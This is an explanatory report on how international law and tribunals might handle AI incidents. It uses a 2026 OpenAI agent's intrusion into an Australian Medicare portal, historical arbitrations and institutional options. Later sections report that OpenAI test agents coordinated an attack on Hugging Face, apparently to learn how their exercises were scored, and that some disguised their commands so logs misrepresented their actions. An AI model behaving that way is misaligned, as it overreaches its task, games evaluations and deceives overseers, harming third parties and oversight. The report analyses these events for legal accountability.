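The closest precedent for a specialist AI chamber is the ICJ's seven-member Chamber for Environmental Matters, which never received a case. The court created it in 1993, partly because it expected more environmental disputes after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. According to Chartier's *Chamber for Environmental Matters*, the court may also have wanted to weaken calls for a separate environmental court. The ICJ stopped electing members to the chamber after thirteen years.

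Environmental disputes did reach the court during that time. Hungary and Slovakia argued over dams on the Danube, and in 2006 Argentina brought its complaint about the pulp mills in Uruguay. The full court heard both cases. Both parties had to agree to send a case to the chamber, and they had little reason to do so. Its members were ordinary ICJ judges, its procedure was much the same, and the parties could not influence who sat on it. If they wanted a smaller bench, a special chamber for their case gave them more control.

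It was also unclear what counted as an environmental case. The Danube dispute involved pollution and water levels, but it also depended on whether Hungary could lawfully end a treaty. Rosalyn Higgins, the court's president in 2006, concluded that states preferred to treat environmental law as part of international law in general. Chartier is reluctant to call the chamber a complete failure, since the court did establish itself as a forum for environmental disputes, though it did so through the full court rather than the chamber.

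An AI chamber on the same model would probably have the same difficulty. In the break-in, the injured government might describe the case as one about AI safety, while its opponent might say it was about a state's responsibility for a private company. If the chamber needed both governments' consent to hear the case, either could insist on the full court. States also never used the two specialist chambers of the ICJ's predecessor, one for labour and one for transport and communications.

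A treaty can make a specialist chamber more useful by giving it a job no other body has. The Law of the Sea Convention sends certain questions about deep-seabed mining to a dedicated chamber of its tribunal in Hamburg. In 2011 that chamber advised on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. A treaty limiting compute could send every dispute about counting training runs to one chamber, so the parties would not have to choose it after one arose.

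### How one government closed the WTO's appeals court

The WTO has come closer than the ICJ to a court that members cannot avoid. Every government that joins accepts its dispute system in advance. If talks between two members fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally three people chosen for that case. The other government can block the first request but not the second, because members then create the panel unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods* reports that India blocked China's first request for a panel on its technology tariffs and solar incentives in May 2026, but China got the panel when it asked again.

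The losing government could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them heard each appeal. Their ruling became binding unless every WTO member voted to reject it, which never happened because the winner would have had to vote against a ruling in its own favor.

The weakness was that appointing a member of the WTO's Appellate Body required consensus, so any government could prevent it. The United States began blocking all new appointments in 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left too few to hear a new appeal. The last member's term expired the following year.

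The United States complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its authority and created obligations that governments had never accepted. US officials also objected that it expected panels to follow its earlier rulings. Consistent rulings are one of the main attractions of a permanent court, but they also mean that a government that thinks an early ruling was wrong can expect to lose on the same point again. Presidents of both parties have maintained the block.

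On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again, and at the previous month's meeting it had listed 56 examples of overreach from between 2000 and 2019. Under the ICJ's election rules, a majority of that size could have filled the seats years ago.

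Closing the Appellate Body also damaged the panels below it. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no members and leave the case unresolved. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia did this in 2022 after the European Union won a ruling against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. A complainant can therefore no longer be sure that a ruling in its favor will bind its opponent. Governments still use the system, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals.

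### A pool of arbitrators in place of the court

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up their own substitute for WTO appeals, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on an existing WTO rule that lets members settle a dispute by arbitration if they agree to, so the founders did not need American permission. Participants promise to use arbitration for appeals in their disputes with one another, rather than appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases.

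Participants in the WTO arbitration scheme share a standing pool of ten arbitrators. A random draw selects three for each appeal, as The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* explains. Unlike the Permanent Court of Arbitration's roster, this one does not let governments choose arbitrators for their own cases, so neither side can appoint a sympathetic lawyer or delay the appeal by refusing to appoint anyone. The participants have kept one of the main advantages of a court without needing every WTO member to approve the appointments.

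Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members, which together account for 60.4% of world trade. The 62 include the European Union and each of its 27 member states. If the EU counts once, participation has grown from 19 in 2020 to 35. China, Japan, Brazil and Canada take part, but the United States and India do not. Britain joined in 2025 after its government saw "no immediate prospect" of ending the deadlock, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025).

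The pool appears to have issued only two awards. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The second, in July 2025, decided an appeal between the EU and China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The arbitrators overturned part of the panel's ruling and found against China.

Two awards are too few to show whether the pool will produce rulings as consistent as a court's. But the number of appeals understates the pool's value, because participants have also settled disputes or accepted a panel's ruling without appealing. They might have behaved differently if the loser could have blocked the ruling by appealing to a body unable to hear the case.

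Governments outside the arrangement can also use the same approach for a single dispute. In 2026, the EU and Indonesia, which was not a participant, agreed on a procedure that allows appeal arbitration in their long-running dispute over palm oil.

Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the WTO's Appellate Body to remain closed for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member. Durkee (2026), in *From Promise to Precarity*, reports that the trade scholar Rachel Brewster is pessimistic about the WTO's near future but sees more room for agreements among willing groups of states. States that wanted a tribunal for AI could start the same way, with a shared pool of arbitrators and a promise to use it, and let others join later.

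Such a promise would still bind only those who made it. At the WTO's November 2026 meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs. The United States refused this first request but cannot refuse a second. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The pool of arbitrators that Brazil helped create cannot hear it either, because the United States has not joined.

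## Could an AI incident become a legal claim between states?

An AI incident can become a claim between states if one government shows that another broke a legal duty owed to it, and if some tribunal has jurisdiction. Australia would probably fail on both points in a claim over the OpenAI break-in of 2026, although a very similar claim succeeded in 1872.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare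 breach* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that it may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that there was no evidence it had reached patient records.

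Australia directed its complaints at OpenAI and does not appear to have accused the United States of breaking international law. A claim between the two governments is therefore hypothetical. The United States would be the defendant because it is the company's home state.

### Which rule was broken?

Lawyers would start with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not list those obligations, and Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* notes that many of them remain uncertain for new technologies. Australia could try to base a claim on three obligations.

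The first is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its territory. A foreign official who entered a Canberra office and copied files without permission would violate it, but states disagree about whether a remote intrusion does. France said in 2019 that any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems breaches its sovereignty. The African Union took a similar position in 2024 and rejected any minimum level of harm. Germany accepts the rule but excludes negligible effects. Britain said in 2018 that there was no such rule for cyber operations, and in 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer said his department's view had similarities with Britain's. Australia could win only under the French or African view, because the agent copied some statistics and left the portal working.

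The non-intervention rule is less controversial but fits the facts badly. It forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. An agent looking up medical spending did not force Australia to do anything.

Both rules restrict only states, so Australia would also have to show that the agent's conduct counted as an act of the United States. It could avoid that step by relying on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm other states.

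### Was it an act of the United States?

Attribution is the legal test of whether an act counts as the act of a state. Articles 4 and 5 cover government bodies and private bodies that the law has given governmental powers, and OpenAI is neither. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. There is no public sign that anyone in the US government knew about the research task, let alone ordered the break-in. OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend".

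Government contracts with OpenAI would not be enough to attribute the company's conduct to the United States. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the *contra* rebels in Nicaragua, but it refused to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof of "effective control" over the operations during which the abuses occurred.

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later adopts that conduct as its own. The ICJ held Iran responsible for the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, partly because Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The United States would have to do something comparable, such as defending the break-in as its own policy, and silence would not be enough.

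The answer would be different if a government had been running the agent. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, warns that a government could lose control of AI agents it uses for cyber operations, with more dangerous results than the incidents at private companies. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in that role, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a US military agent strayed from its assigned target into the Medicare portal, the United States probably could not avoid responsibility by saying that nobody had told the agent to go there.

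### What care did the United States owe?

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act it did not commit. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

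Governments disagree about whether this duty applies online. France, Germany and Japan say it does. A UN expert group that included the United States put a similar principle in a 2015 report, but only as a voluntary norm. In 2021 the United States said it had not found enough evidence in states' behaviour to support a general legal duty of due diligence. In a dispute, it would therefore first deny that the duty existed, and only then argue about whether it had complied.

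Even if a tribunal accepted the rule, Australia would have trouble proving that the United States knew about the break-in. OpenAI seems to have discovered it about two months after it happened, and nothing made public shows that US officials knew sooner. The delay between 12 August and 10 September is the most troubling part of the company's conduct, but the United States would have had a duty to warn only if its officials had known too. A memo showing that they learned of the breach in August and said nothing would make Australia's case much stronger.

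Australia could also argue that the United States should have regulated AI developers before the incident. International environmental law supports such a duty, dating back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate. E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025) interprets this as requiring robust regulation of private companies. A tribunal would have to extend the reasoning from pollution to computer intrusions and decide whether the harm to Australia was significant.

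The United States could reply that it already prohibits hacking. But Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, so it may not deter a company whose agent breaks in unprompted. The reply would also weaken with each new incident. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said in its 2011 opinion on seabed mining that riskier activities require greater care, and no government could easily call this risk unforeseeable after the disclosures of July and September 2026.

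### What could Australia recover?

In November, Albanese called the direct implications of the break-in "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Minor implications would limit the remedy but would not defeat a sovereignty claim, because a state can violate another's sovereignty without causing material damage.

The articles on state responsibility require a state that breaks international law to stop the breach, to offer assurances against repetition where circumstances call for them, and to make reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology or an admission of the breach. Australia could claim the cost of investigating the break-in and securing its systems. The United States could ask for a reduction under Article 39, which takes the injured state's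 negligence into account, because the portal was outdated and Australian officials did not detect the intrusion themselves.

If Australia lost little money, it might get only a declaration that the United States had broken the law. Albania got one in the Corfu Channel case. The court ruled that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission after the explosions, and it treated that ruling as sufficient satisfaction.

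Australia has already obtained some of what it might seek in a claim, but from OpenAI rather than from another state. The company apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). A tribunal could hardly have ordered anything more useful, but international law does not require OpenAI to keep its promise.

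### Could any tribunal hear the case?

No existing tribunal appears to have jurisdiction without new American consent. Australia accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, but the United States does not. The most relevant treaty between them is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which requires members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers. Its dispute clause allows arbitration or referral to the ICJ only if both governments agree.

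A newer UN cybercrime convention has a stronger clause, which lets either party take an unresolved dispute to arbitration. If the two cannot organise the arbitration within six months, either can take the dispute to the ICJ. States may opt out of the clause when they join. Australia signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

The two governments could still agree to arbitrate this one dispute, but the United States would have little reason to, and Australia might not want to damage relations with its main ally over some copied statistics.

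### The *Alabama* Claims

The United States once brought a very similar claim against Britain. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Laird shipyard near Liverpool built a fast steamship for an agent of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. Britain was neutral, and its law forbade equipping a warship there for use against a friendly country. The agent tried to get around the law by having the ship built without guns.

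Charles Francis Adams, the US minister in London, sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose and asked it to intervene. Officials forwarded the papers to a senior legal adviser who had fallen seriously ill, which delayed the response by several days. On 29 July the ship left on what looked like a trial run and never came back. It took on guns near the Azores and, as the CSS *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty vessels, mostly American merchant ships. A US warship sank it off Cherbourg in 1864.

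After the American Civil War, the United States demanded compensation for the losses caused by the *Alabama* and other British-built or British-supplied cruisers. The British foreign secretary, Lord Russell, refused arbitration in 1865 because he thought his government was the only guardian of its own honour. The two governments later negotiated a settlement, but the US Senate rejected it in 1869. Senator Charles Sumner argued that Britain had also prolonged the war, which implied damages of about two billion dollars.

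The Treaty of Washington of 1871 broke the deadlock. Britain expressed regret for the escape of the ships, and the two governments agreed on three rules for the arbitrators to apply:

- A neutral government must use due diligence to stop anyone from equipping a ship in its territory if it has reasonable ground to believe that the ship will fight a country with which it is at peace. It must take the same care to stop such a ship from leaving.
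- It must not let either side in the war use its ports as a naval base, or to obtain more weapons or recruits.
- It must use due diligence in its ports, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent violations of these duties.

Britain agreed that the arbitrators could judge it as though these rules had been law in 1862, but it did not concede that they had been.

The United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil each named one of the five arbitrators, who sat in Geneva. The case nearly collapsed when the United States included the cost of prolonging the war in its written argument and Britain threatened to withdraw. Britain dropped the threat after the arbitrators announced in June 1872 that international law gave no basis for compensating such indirect losses.

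On 14 September 1872 the tribunal ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold. All five arbitrators held Britain responsible for the *Alabama*, four for the *Florida*, and three for what the *Shenandoah* did after recruiting sailors in Melbourne, then a British colonial port. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign the award, but Britain paid it the following year.

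Two parts of the reasoning would help Australia. The arbitrators said a neutral government must take care in proportion to the danger its failure would create for the countries at war. They also rejected Britain's excuse that its own laws had given it too little power to act. On that reasoning, the United States could not use a gap in its hacking law to defend itself. But many governments thought the Geneva standard too demanding, and in 1907 they adopted a milder one that requires a neutral state to use only "the means at its disposal".

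| | *Alabama* | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The Confederate crew of a privately built British ship | A private American company's AI agent |
| What did the home government know? | The US minister had warned it before the ship left | No public sign that it knew in advance |
| Which rule would the arbitrators apply? | Three rules in the 1871 treaty | No agreed rule |
| What did the other country lose? | Merchant ships and cargoes with a market value | Control over some files, and the cost of investigating |
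| Did both governments consent? | Yes, by treaty | No |

Britain agreed to arbitrate mainly out of self-interest. It had the world's largest merchant fleet and feared that a future enemy would buy cruisers in neutral American ports, so it stood to gain from a rule that would also bind the United States. The 1871 treaty also dealt with fishing rights and a disputed border, which gave both governments other reasons to sign. The United States might likewise see an advantage in such a rule for AI if a Chinese developer's agent damaged American networks, but it would then have to accept the same duty for its own developers.

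### Liability without fault

In the *Alabama* case, the United States had to prove fault by showing that Britain had been careless. This would be difficult in an AI case if the evidence were inside a company or an intelligence agency. Under strict liability, the injured party only has to prove that the activity caused the damage.

States accepted strict liability for satellites in the Space Liability Convention of 1972. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the "launching state" must pay even if it took every precaution. A country counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A government is therefore liable for damage caused by a private rocket launched from its territory, and the claimant does not have to prove that the company's conduct is attributable to the state. For collisions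 in orbit, liability requires fault.

The injured state first makes its claim through diplomatic channels. If the two states have not settled after a year, either can request a claims commission of three people, one chosen by each state and a chair chosen jointly. The UN Secretary-General picks the chair if the states cannot agree on one. If either state refuses to name its member, the chair can decide the case alone. The decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise, it is a recommendation.

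States have never formed such a commission. The best-known claim under the convention arose from Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. The convention may have helped by making it unnecessary to prove Soviet carelessness, but Canada also relied on general international law, and the settlement did not specify which argument had persuaded the Soviet Union.

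An AI treaty similar to the 1972 space convention could make a developer's home state pay for damage caused by the developer's AI agents, but it would need a broader definition of damage. The space convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, so copied statistics would probably not count. It would also be harder to identify a single responsible state when the developer, the user and the servers are in different countries, whereas a rocket leaves from a known place. The United States and China might also refuse to accept liability for damage their AI industries cause abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted comparable liability for space objects, but satellites rarely hit anything on the ground.

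American lawyers are having a related argument about the liability of companies. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* proposes applying a US doctrine that imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Courts weigh six factors, including how likely serious harm is, whether care can eliminate the risk and how common the activity is. A developer could argue that using AI agents is common because millions of people do it every day, but that argument is weaker for testing models with their safeguards removed, which far fewer organisations do.

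### When both sides are companies

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused more alarm than the Medicare incident but gave no government a claim against another. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack during testing, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026).

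OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the dispute is a matter for American law. Even an AI treaty modelled on the space convention would not cover it, because that convention excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals. If Hugging Face had been French, France could have taken up its complaint, but the company would normally have had to try the American courts first. France would then have faced the same problems as Australia with attribution, due diligence and jurisdiction.

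Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* The law professors quoted there thought a civil suit was more likely to succeed than a prosecution. One of them, Ryan Calo, said OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that later defendants would find it harder to call such an incident unforeseeable.

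### What lawyers proposed in 2026

Eight days before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, had already helped found the Oxford Process. This group publishes statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, including those against health care. According to Harvard Law School, more than 100 experts signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI. Koh said its founders acted because official efforts to develop such norms had stalled.

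Statements like these could help a tribunal decide what due diligence requires of a state with AI developers, but they cannot bind a government that disagrees. Some lawyers think existing law is sufficient. A January 2024 article in Just Security, for example, argued that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. That may be true of the rule against using force, but it is less convincing for the Medicare case, where the governments disagree about the general rules themselves. The *Alabama* arbitrators avoided such a disagreement because the parties had already written the rules.

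Other proposals concern institutions. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog started from a proposal China made in July 2025 and argued for a dedicated AI organisation, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee doubts that governments will soon agree on comprehensive rules and sees emergency arrangements such as the US-China incident channel as the minimum they might accept.

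Changes to national law could produce a case sooner. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps in developers' liability. In November Australia accepted 18 recommendations from its own review of the Medicare incident. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful AI model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would give the company, rather than the state, a duty like the one Britain breached in 1862, and Australian prosecutors could bring a case in their own courts without the US government's consent.

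## How have tribunals settled disputed technical facts?

A tribunal hearing the Medicare break-in case would have to establish what the agent did and why before applying any rule. Earlier tribunals sent specialists to investigate, appointed scientists to assist the arbitrators, split a case between an engineer and a court, or left judges to choose between rival experts. In most of those cases both governments could collect a good deal of evidence themselves, but in an AI case the developer would hold most of it.

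### Admirals investigate a fleet

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The Russians killed two fishermen, sank a trawler and hit one of their own cruisers. Their commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, insisted that torpedo boats had been there, and many people in Britain wanted war.

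In November the two governments agreed to an international commission of inquiry, a procedure created by the 1899 Hague treaty. The commission consisted of five admirals, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. It sat in Paris and heard both the fishermen and Russian officers whom the fleet had left in Spain to testify. On 26 February 1905 the majority found that no torpedo boats had been present and that Rozhestvensky was not justified in opening fire. The Russian commissioner disagreed. The commissioners added that their findings did not discredit Rozhestvensky's ability or humanity, which made the report easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

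The Hague treaty confined such inquiries to facts, but Britain and Russia had also asked the admirals to determine who was responsible and how much they were to blame. Although the admirals applied no rule of law, their finding that the shooting was unjustified left little for a court to decide. Similarly, a 1962 inquiry into a Danish frigate's pursuit of a Scottish trawler found that the frigate's gunfire had exceeded the legitimate use of force.

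Engineers could serve on an AI inquiry as admirals did on the Dogger Bank inquiry. But the Dogger Bank fishermen had seen the attack and could contradict the Russian officers, while the victim of an AI agent sees only what reaches its own servers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those records could show what the agents had done, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions and written reasoning.

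### Scientists who could set the limits

The Trail Smelter arbitration lasted much longer, because the arbitrators had to control the smelter's operation as well as find out what damage it had done. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter, at Trail in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1935 the United States and Canada agreed to send the dispute to three arbitrators: Charles Warren of the United States, Robert Greenshields of Canada and Jan Frans Hostie of Belgium (*Trail Smelter Case*, 1941). Each government also appointed a scientist to help them.

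The agreement spared the arbitrators a long argument about whether Canada should pay for damage. They had to decide how much damage the smelter had caused since 1932, whether it had to stop, and what "measures or regime" it should adopt, in the words of *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*. In April 1938 they awarded the United States $78,000 for damage up to 1937. They did not yet know enough about how the gas moved through the valley to set permanent limits on the smelter, so they set temporary ones and had technical consultants study the weather and the fumes until 1940.

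The final award, of 11 March 1941, set detailed operating rules for the smelter. The smelter had to run weather instruments and gas recorders. Its hourly limit on sulphur depended on the season, the time of day and how turbulent the air was, since still air trapped the gas in the valley. If a recorder near the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, the smelter had to cut its emissions or shut down, unless the wind was favourable.

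The arbitrators also expected the science to change. From 1943 either government could ask for different limits, and if the other refused, two scientists, one chosen by each government, would decide. If the scientists could not agree, they would appoint a third.

A tribunal could impose a similar regime on an AI developer, requiring it to test its agents in a sealed network, keep complete logs and suspend any model that escaped the network more often than an agreed rate. But a developer may replace a model within months, so any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. The scientists' power to change the threshold would therefore matter more than the original number.

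Another part of the 1941 award might help a defendant. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the tribunal held that a state is responsible for fumes only when the harm is serious and established by "clear and convincing evidence". The United States could collect such evidence in its own fields, but Australia would need to get much of its evidence from OpenAI.

### An engineer beside a court

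The Indus Waters Treaty limits how India may build hydroelectric plants on rivers that flow into Pakistan. A neutral expert decides technical questions listed in the treaty, such as how much water a plant may store, and a Court of Arbitration hears all other disputes. The expert's decisions bind both governments and the court.

In 2007 Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, decided the first case referred to a neutral expert. He approved much of India's design for the Baglihar dam but required changes, including less storage, and both governments accepted his decision. He also had to interpret the treaty, which he thought allowed India to lower a reservoir far enough to flush out silt. In 2013, in a case about India's Kishenganga project, a Court of Arbitration rejected that interpretation for future plants and held that Lafitte's decision applied only to Baglihar.

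In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to rule on the designs of the Kishenganga and Ratle plants, while India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, halted both requests that December because it feared contradictory rulings, then let them proceed in 2022. India boycotted the court, which it considered unlawfully formed, but took part before the neutral expert, Michel Lino. In January 2025 Lino found that he was competent to decide all seven points of difference.

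India also stopped taking part in Lino's proceedings after it put the treaty "in abeyance" in April 2025. He continued without India, holding a session in Vienna that November with only Pakistan present. In January 2026 the court ordered India to produce operating logbooks from Baglihar and Kishenganga, but India says it has never recognised the court. A tribunal seeking an AI developer's logs could face the same refusal.

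Dividing an AI case this way would let a computer scientist decide questions that lawyers are badly placed to answer, such as whether a set of logs is complete. A question like "Did the company control the agent?" would be harder to assign, because it depends both on how the software worked and on what "control" means in law. A treaty would need to specify in advance who decides which questions are technical. Otherwise each government will ask for the forum where it expects to win, as India and Pakistan did.

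### Judges choose between rival experts

In the *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ had no engineer of its own. The parties submitted thousands of pages of data on their shared river and disagreed about almost all of it. Several of their scientists addressed the court as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them.

On 20 April 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the river commission before authorising the mills. By eleven votes to three, it found that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. Argentina blamed a bloom of algae in February 2009 on phosphorus from the one mill that had opened, but the judges thought Argentina had not proved the connection.

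Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented, mainly over how the court had handled the science. They thought the court could not weigh such evidence alone and should have appointed its own experts, as Article 50 of its Statute allows. They also criticised its practice of consulting experts informally, because the parties cannot challenge advice they never see.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice sent naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to the Albanian coast to find out whether lookouts there could have missed someone laying mines. The officers concluded that the lookouts would have noticed, and the judges relied heavily on this finding when they held that Albania must have known about the minefield.

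After 2010 the court began appointing experts again. In 2016 it appointed two specialists in landforms to examine the coast at the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and it used their findings to draw a maritime boundary in 2018. In 2020 it appointed four experts to help calculate what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war there. The judges awarded $325 million in 2022 but made little use of the expert estimate of deaths, which included people who had died from the war's wider effects and did not show how many deaths Uganda was responsible for. An AI expert could make the same mistake by measuring how often a model fails when the judges need to know what it did in the incident under dispute.

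### What OpenAI showed outside investigators

The closest thing so far to a technical inquiry into an AI incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had no legal power to demand anything. OpenAI set the period they would examine and agreed to seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI proposed one of the seven, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

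The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how much damage the intrusion did. A government with a legal claim would want answers to all three questions.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They worked from about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they received a more complete set only on the last visit, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports. Their account after six days on site was much better than it would have been after the first two.

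METR had earlier published a list, summarised by The Decoder, of what investigators of a serious incident would need. The investigators' access met some of those needs but not others.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
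| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

The investigators could estimate how much was missing because they also had the contents of the message board the agents used to communicate. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. A tribunal's expert could check a company's disclosures in a similar way. Records from the victim's servers would make the check stronger, since OpenAI supplied both sets of data here.

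### What they could establish

The investigators found that OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and told them to use only one specified weakness in each. Many could not be solved that way. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises would be scored. These findings are strong evidence that no person ordered the attack.

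The investigation is less helpful on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. Agents on the message board gave one another assignments, and one researcher said that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some circumstances. The investigators could not examine whether this training explained what happened.

They also had reason to doubt some of the records, because around 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The examples were small and obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. A court that usually checks whether a person has altered a document would here also have to check whether the agent had altered the record of its own behaviour.

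There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a long time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Without it, they could not have studied the incident in the time they had. In a contested case, each government should probably analyse all the material with different software and show the tribunal the original passages behind every important claim.

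### Behaviour that may not repeat

Tribunals prefer to send someone to inspect the evidence. The naval officers could still visit the Albanian coast in 1949, but an AI model may behave differently when it is run again. Its output is partly random, and a small change in the task or the websites it can reach may change what it does. The company may also have altered or withdrawn the model.

An expert could still run the model hundreds of times under similar conditions and report how often it tried to break in. If it tried in one run out of five, the developer would find it hard to call the incident a freak event. The tribunal should be more cautious if the model never tried, because the expert may have failed to recreate whatever set it off. Reruns would not replace the original logs, so a developer would have to preserve both the logs and the exact version of the model.

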